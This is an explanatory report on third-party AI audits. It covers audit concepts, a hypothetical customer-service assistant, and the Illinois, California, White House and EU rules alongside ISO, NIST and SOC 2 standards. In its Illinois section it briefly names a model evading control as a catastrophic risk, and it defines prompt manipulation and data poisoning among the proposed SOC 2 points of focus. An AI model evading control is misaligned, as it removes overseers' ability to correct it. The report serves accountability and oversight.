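# Third-party AI auditing: what an external auditor needs from an organisation's internal policies and procedures

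## What a third-party AI audit is and how one proceeds

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports its findings. Customers, regulators and insurers want such audits because they cannot inspect the organisation themselves and have reason to doubt its own account. Most of the method comes from quality management, where the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the common guidelines, and from accounting, where standard-setters have written rules on how much evidence a conclusion needs.

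ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are requirements taken from a law, a standard or the organisation's own published commitments. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation or a government agency examines it. An audit by an outside contractor is still a first-party audit if the contractor does it on the organisation's behalf and for the organisation's own purposes.

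A hypothetical company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and complaints. It buys access to another company's language model and adds its own instructions, documents and software. Last year it released 1,200 changes to the assistant, and its policy requires a named reviewer to sign off each change before release. If the company's compliance staff check those sign-offs, that is a first-party audit. If a large business customer sends its own staff to check them before renewing a contract, that is a second-party audit. If an independent body checks them, that is a third-party audit.

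### What every audit needs

An audit needs an auditee (the organisation being audited), a subject, criteria, evidence and a reader who relies on the result. The subject is whatever the auditor measures, such as the assistant or the way the company approves changes to it.

An audit's result can depend on the criteria used. The guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national reprint of the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, gives an example that fits the invented company. One organisation might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolves to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. An assistant that stonewalls every complaint would fail the complaints measure but could still pass the purchases measure if its customers have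 nowhere else to go. Readers therefore learn little from a report that "customers are satisfied" unless the auditor names the measure.

Audit evidence is the records, test results, observations and interviews that the auditor relies on for a conclusion. In the 2025 draft of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, evidence must be relevant to the criteria and verifiable, and auditors generally work from samples because time and money are limited. A manager's statement that "we always review changes" is a lead for the auditor to follow up, and dated approvals can confirm it.

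An audit is more than a private check because its report is written for someone else to read. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines an assurance engagement by its purpose, which is to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject.

### Evaluations, red-team exercises, certificates and consultancy

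People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work that lack one or more of these parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation operating it. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit, which may include both, is a systematic examination by a qualified party to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

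A model evaluation of the invented company's assistant might ask it 500 refund questions and count the wrong answers. An auditor can use the count once they have a criterion to compare it with, such as a maximum error rate, and know which version the testers used and who chose the questions. In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately attack the system, acting as a hostile or careless user might, to find ways to make it fail. Any failure they cause reveals a real weakness, but if they cause none, the company learns only that this team found nothing with the time and access it had.

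Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or person meets a specified standard. It usually results from an audit, but many audits end in a report without a certificate. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition, class certification audits as third-party audits, along with audits done under statute or regulation, and refer certification bodies to a separate standard for the requirements that apply to them.

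Consultancy is the service most easily passed off as an audit. A consultant agrees the scope with the client, investigates, and recommends improvements, generally for the client's use alone. The IAASB excludes such work from assurance. But under the guidance that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reprints, any service that meets the definition of assurance counts as assurance, whatever the contract calls it. An agreed-upon procedures engagement falls between consultancy and assurance. The practitioner carries out steps the client has agreed to and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what procedures are necessary and can add more when something looks wrong. So if the invented company publishes a friendly letter from a firm that "reviewed its AI governance", a careful reader would check what criteria the firm used, whether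 it drew a conclusion, and who chose the tests.

### Whether a control would work, and whether people followed it

Auditors give much of their attention to internal controls, which are steps the organisation has built into its work to prevent or detect a failure, such as a sign-off before release. A control can fail in two separate ways, and auditors test for both.

Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its purpose if people followed it. Suppose a restaurant requires a cook to check the fridge temperature every morning and throw out the food if it is too warm. If the fridge tends to fail in the afternoon, the control is poorly designed, however diligent the cook is. Operating effectiveness is whether people followed the control throughout the period audited. If the restaurant moves the check to a suitable time but the log is blank for most of August, the control is not operating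 effectively, even though its design is now sound.

The distinction is standard in financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, requires both tests in *AS 2201*, its standard on financial controls. Both tests include checking whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so. At the invented company, a junior reviewer who cannot block a release is a problem even if every form is signed. Under the standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, or instances in which someone did not follow it. How many the auditor can tolerate depends on the risk.

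A written policy tells an auditor how an organisation's controls are designed, but it is hardly any evidence of how they operate. Organisations preparing for a first audit often have the policy but lack records of the controls in operation.

### How strong the conclusion is

Auditors also state how sure they are, using one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather more evidence and conclude that the criteria were met. For limited assurance, they gather less and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the criteria were not met. The difference is like that between a mechanic who puts a car on a lift, tests the brakes, drives it and declares it roadworthy, and one who walks round it, asks the owner a few questions and reports seeing nothing wrong.

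In a reasonable assurance report, the auditor writes that "in our opinion" the organisation has complied, in all material respects, with the criteria. In a limited assurance report, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. For limited assurance, the auditor may sample fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and do little or no testing of controls. According to guidance reprinted by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, limited assurance can range from slightly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, which is why the report ordinarily describes the auditor's work in more detail. Readers need that description to judge how much assurance the report provides.

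Reasonable assurance is not certainty either. Auditors sample, they exercise judgement, and most of their evidence is persuasive without being conclusive.

### Three subjects that are easy to confuse

An AI audit can cover a single system, the organisation's management system, or compliance with a law or a published commitment. A management system is the connected set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews that an organisation uses to run an activity, not a piece of software. A good result on any one of the three is weak evidence about the other two, as the invented company illustrates.

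An auditor who tests only the system tests one version of it. If the auditor finds the assistant's answers accurate in March, customers will be using a different version by April, because the assistant changes 23 times a week, or about 1,200 times a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The accurate answers in March might also be due more to luck than to the organisation's controls. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that a company's controls may have a serious weakness even when its financial statements contain no material error.

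The assistant can still give wrong advice about refunds when the management system is in good order. A reviewer with the authority to refuse may sign off every change, but the review can miss errors if it relies on a poor set of test questions. Even a strong result on the management system goes out of date, because conditions change and people may follow procedures less closely over time.

Compliance is separate from both the assistant's accuracy and the soundness of the release process. The company may have promised on its website that any customer can reach a human agent at any time. If nobody staffs the phones after six, the company is breaking that promise, however well the assistant and the release process work. The company may also comply fully with a law that requires it to tell customers they are talking to a machine, even if the machine's answers are bad.

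Brundage and colleagues call wrong conclusions of this kind "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the whole from one part, such as a model tested in isolation. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, so isolated tests of models cannot settle claims about an organisation's safety. Their proposal concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and not firms like the invented company that build on someone else's model. But they add that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. This condition is hard to meet. Where it isn't met, the company's auditor can still report on the release process and the assistant's behaviour, but should record the unexamined model as a scope limitation, meaning something relevant that the auditor could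 not or did not examine.

### The stages

Audits follow a fairly fixed order, and the sequence in ISO's current guidelines, from first contact to follow-up, applies to AI with little change. The parties first agree on the criteria, which for the invented company might be its own release policy and its promise about human agents. They also agree on the scope, which covers the systems, teams, locations and period to be audited. The auditor then requests the policies, the change log, the test records and the list of who may approve what, and reads them before interviewing anyone. Next, the auditor does a walkthrough, following one change from the original request to live release, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them at each step what the procedure requires. The PCAOB considers such a walkthrough ordinarily enough to judge design effectiveness. The auditor then tests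 more widely, usually on a sample of the 1,200 changes, to see whether the sign-off came before the release each time, and may test the assistant's answers as well. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach findings, and the company should get a chance to correct factual errors in them without bargaining over the conclusion. The report sets out the criteria, the scope, the work done and the conclusion. Finally, the company fixes the cause of each deviation, and someone checks that the fix works.

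### How AI auditing developed

Accountants faced a version of this problem when companies automated their books in the 1950s. Auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer", as Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) recount in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. In the 1970s, a corporate scandal and a new anti-corruption law pushed US companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves.

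The early audits of AI were also conducted around the computer. Journalists and academics queried live products and recorded the outputs. One such audit found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. These audits greatly raised public awareness, but the auditors usually had no access to training data or intermediate models, and they examined products only after people had been affected.

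Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that companies audit their own systems before launch. Their procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In scoping, the auditors review the intended use and its likely social impact. In mapping, they identify who built what, interview them, and begin listing ways the product could fail. In artifact collection, they gather the documents, including descriptions of the model and its data. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these are sometimes scattered across teams or missing, and that auditors may have to get them written after the fact. They also point out that an AI system can pass every engineering check and still fail its maker's declared ethical standards, just as a power plant can produce electricity dependably while polluting its surroundings.

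The paper illustrates the method on hypothetical projects, so it does not show that the method works. Internal auditors also have reasons to be tactful, because they are employees. The paper's lasting idea is that an internal audit leaves documents that an outside auditor can use later.

In *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called independent audits and evaluations "central to any accountability structure". It wrote that auditors should at least be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. It also wanted them to apply substantive criteria whatever the company had claimed, since a company that promises little could otherwise pass easily. NTIA saw strong arguments for mandatory audits of high-risk systems but doubted that the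 government could yet require them for all such systems, because the auditing field and its methods were too immature. It expected audit requirements to help the field mature faster.

California's governor signed laws in 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who gave assessors more access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier audits, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy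 group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than anyone else.

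## Audits that laws and public commitments require

As of December 2026, few organisations have a legal duty to get an AI audit. An Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to get one from 2028, and six developers have told the White House that they will hire auditors before then. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The European Union requires an outside body to assess some high-risk systems before they can be sold, but lets the makers of many others do the assessment themselves. A firm like the invented company will usually need an audit because a customer's contract requires it. The laws still affect it indirectly, because they determine who may do some of the audit work and how much the developer of the underlying model has to disclose.

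### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes count towards the computing total.

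The invented company trains no model, so the Act does not apply to it. A large company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is harder to classify. The total includes the original training run, but the definition does not make clear whether that run counts when another developer carried it out.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If a developer's revenues first pass $500 million in 2028, it qualifies at the start of 2029 and its audit duty begins on 1 April. Once the duty begins, a developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. From 1 January 2027, large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Failing to file can cost $1,000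 a day.

#### What the auditor measures

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which mostly covers the developer's frontier AI framework (its documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks). The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

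The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. Section 10 also requires the developer to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The developer must publish a report with each new model and regularly send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state. It must not make materially false statements about any of this.

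The Act leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer, so the developer writes many of the audit criteria. If a framework states that "the safety team will consider appropriate testing before release", an auditor can hardly find a deviation from it. If the framework names an officer who must refuse release until the model has passed three specified tests, the auditor can ask for the officer's decisions and the test results. NTIA's worry about companies that promise little applies here. Illinois also fines developers for breaching their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

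The required audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20), and a reader of the audit report could easily miss these gaps. The auditor has to check whether the developer's framework covers incidents and whether staff follow it, but need not check whether each incident report reached the state on time. A developer that wants assurance on incident reporting deadlines or whistleblower protections has to add them to the scope.

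The first auditors may also have little compliance history to examine, because Illinois will start requiring developers to have a framework on the same day it starts requiring them to hire an auditor. An auditor who starts in February 2028 would have only a few weeks of Illinois compliance on which to test operating effectiveness. Developers subject to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act should have older records. That law already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, according to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

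#### Who may audit, and with what access

Illinois does not license or register auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not define these or specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both plausibly claim to comply, so the engagement contract should specify the level of assurance.

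The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, forbid copying, and require confidentiality.

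These limits could make the audit hard to document. An auditor who reads 40 release decisions in a locked room and leaves without notes will struggle to show a reviewer a year later what evidence supports the conclusion. The Act does not specify when a security protocol becomes an obstruction. It also does not expressly mention staff interviews or hands-on testing of models, so a prudent auditor would have both written into the contract.

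#### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the rationale for it, and any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has designated senior people to implement them and given those people enough power
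- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

"Substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement, so a developer could miss a few minor deadlines and still get a favourable report. The assessment of internal controls is stricter, because the auditor must give details even when the developer has complied. The developer will therefore need more than an organisation chart with a "head of safety" on it. The auditor will want to know whether that person has ever delayed a release and what happened afterwards.

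Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to put a redacted copy on its website, together with a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

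Officials can request access to the report, but the Act again lets the developer redact it for them. The section on audits gives them no right to an unredacted copy, though the legislature evidently expected that they might sometimes hold one, because a separate provision exempts any such copy from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

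#### Penalties and the federal alternative

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, with revenues just over $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent, since a report of a material deviation goes on the developer's website and to the attorney general.

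Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own if the state agency designates it as equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and cover both incident reporting and risk assessment. A developer that chose this route would have to declare it, and a breach of the federal standard would then count as a breach of the Illinois Act.

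### California: rules for the auditors

California's two September 2026 laws mainly concern auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry and rules of conduct for them, and SB 813 creates an optional, more selective status.

Under AB 1405, a "covered AI audit" is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The law applies to auditees of any size, so it could apply to the invented company. If a business customer hires an auditor to check that the company keeps its contractual promise to review every change to the assistant, the audit is probably not covered, because it concerns a private contract. If the auditor also checks the controls by which the company complies with a California law on telling customers that they are talking to a machine, that part of the work fits the definition. A test of the accuracy of the assistant's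 answers that does not examine controls is probably not covered.

California's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must list the California laws they work under, their accreditations and the standards they apply, and must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods.

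Registration shows little more than that an auditor has filed these details. The agency must state on its website that it does not endorse registered auditors, and the law does not require them to pass an exam to register. They must, however, assign a team with the necessary skills and follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited organisation for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards.

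The auditor must give the auditee a report containing the scope and objectives, the results and supporting documentation, and, where appropriate, measures to address each deficiency. The report must also describe whether the auditee has implemented and followed its internal safety standards and protocols that are within scope, which concerns the operation of controls as well as their design. Unlike the Illinois list, California's requirements also include a description of the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law.

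The auditee receives the report, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and the documentation supporting its results for at least ten years. A developer that wanted one audit to serve both states would need to reconcile this retention requirement with any limits on copying that it imposed under the Illinois Act.

AB 1405 contains no schedule of fines. The agency can investigate complaints, give an auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem, remove the auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the state attorney general. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about licensed accountants.

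Under SB 813, the agency designates auditors as independent verification organisations when they have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying ways to measure them. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, a year before the registry has to open. Under an explicit provision of the enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), no company has to hire such an organisation or undergo a covered AI audit to develop or operate AI in California.

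A company's main legal reason to commission such an audit would be to prepare for a future lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts of the bill offered companies much more protection. One would have made certification an affirmative defence to liability for injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions, so an audit does not give a company immunity, although a careful report could still help its defence.

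### The White House accord

The nearest deadlines come from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary one-page document usually called the White House accord. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), staff with enough power to act on what they see, third-party evaluation, and an independent board-level committee that reviews reports on the controls.

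The wording commits the companies to very little. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls and audits. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as a US Treasury official, writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because with those words nobody could ever show that a company had broken it.

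The companies added dates in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each has agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

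These dates are an improvement because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But the auditor is due a month before the internal standards, which are the most obvious criteria to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also do not specify what the auditor will examine, what counts as independence, what goes into the report, or whether anyone outside the company will read it. A company could hire a firm for a narrow review of one control, keep the result private, and still meet the December deadline.

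Firms that sell audits have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms. Their complaint is still fair, because a developer choosing between two bids has no agreed minimum standard for judging the cheaper one.

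The accord's definitions and enforcement are both weak. The government's task force on the subject, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, the Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That organisation could eventually supply the missing criteria, although the companies would then be writing their own. Duball reported that at the end of September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse over it.

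Developers that signed the accord and also meet the Illinois thresholds could sensibly fill the gaps by writing their first audit contracts around the Illinois report requirements and adding California's statement of limitations. The first audit would then prepare them for 2028, and readers would know what the auditor had been unable to see.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The provider often does the check itself.

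Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as many medical devices, that EU safety law already requires an outside assessor to check. The assessor then checks the AI as part of the product. Other systems are high-risk because of their use, and the Act lists these uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and biometric identification. For nearly all of them, the provider follows an internal procedure and can put the system on the market without an outside assessment.

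Biometric systems are the exception. If the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards or the Commission's common specifications, it can do the assessment itself or use a notified body, an assessor that a member state has authorised. If it hasn't fully applied them, or if none exist, it must use a notified body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

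A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation. Its certificate lasts up to four years for a listed high-risk use and up to five for a product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which matters to anyone who updates a system as often as the invented company does. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider that describes its expected changes well can avoid a new assessment for them. The company's assistant does not fall under any listed use. If the company adapted it to screen job applicants, that version would normally be high-risk, but the company could assess it internally.

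None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Once they apply, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

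The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers that sign this chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to testing the models themselves.

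The code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the developer shows that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer includes any evaluators' reports in its own report to the EU's AI Office.

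These external evaluators test models, and the code does not require them to check whether staff followed the developer's procedures throughout the year. A developer that meets this part of the code would still need the broader audit that Illinois requires.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What is examined | From when | Who may do it | Report and readers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
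| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenues over $500 million | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance, material deviations, internal controls, method; redacted copy public within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
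| California AB 1405 | Auditors who conduct covered AI audits | Controls needed to comply with state law | 1 January 2029 | Registered auditors only | Results, deficiencies, limitations; goes to the auditee | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek designation | The auditor's expertise and independence | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors the state designates | Yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding, to the agency and legislature | Suspension or loss of designation |
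| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Not defined | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Not defined | Not defined | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | The system's conformity with the Act | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | The provider itself or a notified body, depending on the system | Certificate if a notified body is used; authorities can request the documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
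| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's capabilities and risks | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Qualified independent external evaluators | Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's own | None for breaching the code itself; fines under the AI Act |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | Enforced since July 2023; audit no more than a year old | Independent auditor | Public summary of results | Up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 per violation |

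## Standards an auditor can measure against

Illinois will make auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and the White House accord doesn't define the auditor's task. Whoever commissions an AI audit therefore has to choose the standards, and usually needs two: one that supplies the audit criteria for the auditee, and one that governs the auditor's evidence, independence and wording of the conclusion. ISO has a standard of each kind, and their similar numbers make them easy to confuse. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that develop or use AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that certify those organisations.

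Standards for auditees differ in whether anyone tests the AI system itself. Under most of them, the auditor examines only how the organisation manages the system.

### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for an AI management system. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, under which the organisation must:

- decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers (clause 4)
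- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5)
- assess the risks of its AI systems, choose how to treat them, and assess the possible effects on people and society (clause 6)
- provide competent staff and keep its documents under control (clause 7)
- carry out these plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes (clause 8)
- measure the results, including through internal audits (clause 9)
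- correct deviations and their causes (clause 10)

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, ranging from policies and data to suppliers and information for users. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex, then writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The invented company trains no model, so it might exclude the controls on acquiring data. An auditor should question that, because the assistant draws its answers from the company's own refund documents, and an outdated document produces wrong answers.

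One of the annex's controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. A certifier checks that the organisation has such measures and uses them, but doesn't put 500 refund questions to the assistant, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. Sensiba, an audit firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, acknowledges that the standard does not measure whether the safeguards work on a particular agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions, such as changing an order, as well as produce text. Sensiba said this while advertising audits against a rival standard, but it is accurate.

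A successful audit against ISO/IEC 42001 produces a certificate and a report, and the company usually keeps the report private. The certificate may cover only one product or office, so a customer should check its scope and ask for the statement of applicability.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. There is no certificate for it, so a supplier that calls itself "NIST certified" for AI is making a false claim. The framework groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and documents the limits of that finding. The organisation chooses its own test methods and pass marks. It can also write a "profile" of the outcomes it aims for, which an auditor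 can measure against if it is specific enough.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing EN 18286, a quality-management standard for providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and released a draft for public comment in October 2025. The Act requires these providers to have procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and the standard is meant to explain how to meet that requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute because it lets an organisation judge risks largely in the light of its own objectives, whereas EN 18286 has to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people the systems affect. An auditor using EN 18286 would check the provider's test procedures and records without necessarily running any tests. The result would go into the provider's compliance file, or support a certificate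 where the Act requires an outside assessor.

### SOC 2 and the AI Controls Matrix

Business customers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, a licensed accountant follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine the supplier's controls over an information system. The accountant assesses the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses which of the others to include.

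A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. It includes the supplier's description of its system, the accountant's opinion, and a list of the controls with the tests performed and any deviations found. That list makes a Type 2 report more informative than most certificates, though customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

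SOC 2 already covers one of the invented company's controls, the reviewer's sign-off before each release, because its security criteria include the testing and approval of changes. The accountant doesn't test whether the assistant's refund advice is right. The closest criteria are those for processing integrity, which concern whether a system processes information completely and accurately, but even under these the accountant examines the company's controls over accuracy rather than the advice itself.

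The current Trust Services Criteria contain nothing specific to AI. Firms instead fit AI risks under the general headings, as Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* does with the internal-control framework that the criteria are based on. Two suppliers with similar assistants can therefore get SOC 2 reports that differ greatly in how much they cover AI. The AICPA's pending revisions, as of August 2026, do not add AI criteria. They concern the general rules for accountants' work, and Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* warns against confusing one of the amended sections with the Trust Services Criteria.

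In October the AICPA proposed revising the criteria themselves, and this proposal does cover AI. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists new "points of focus" on:

- AI governance and model monitoring
- prompt manipulation (wording an input so that a model ignores its instructions)
- data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from)
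- the management of training data
- disclosure that AI generated an output
- the risks of automated decisions

Under the existing criteria, points of focus illustrate what a control might address, and the accountant does not have to assess each one separately. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a supplier could get a clean report without having a control for every point of focus.

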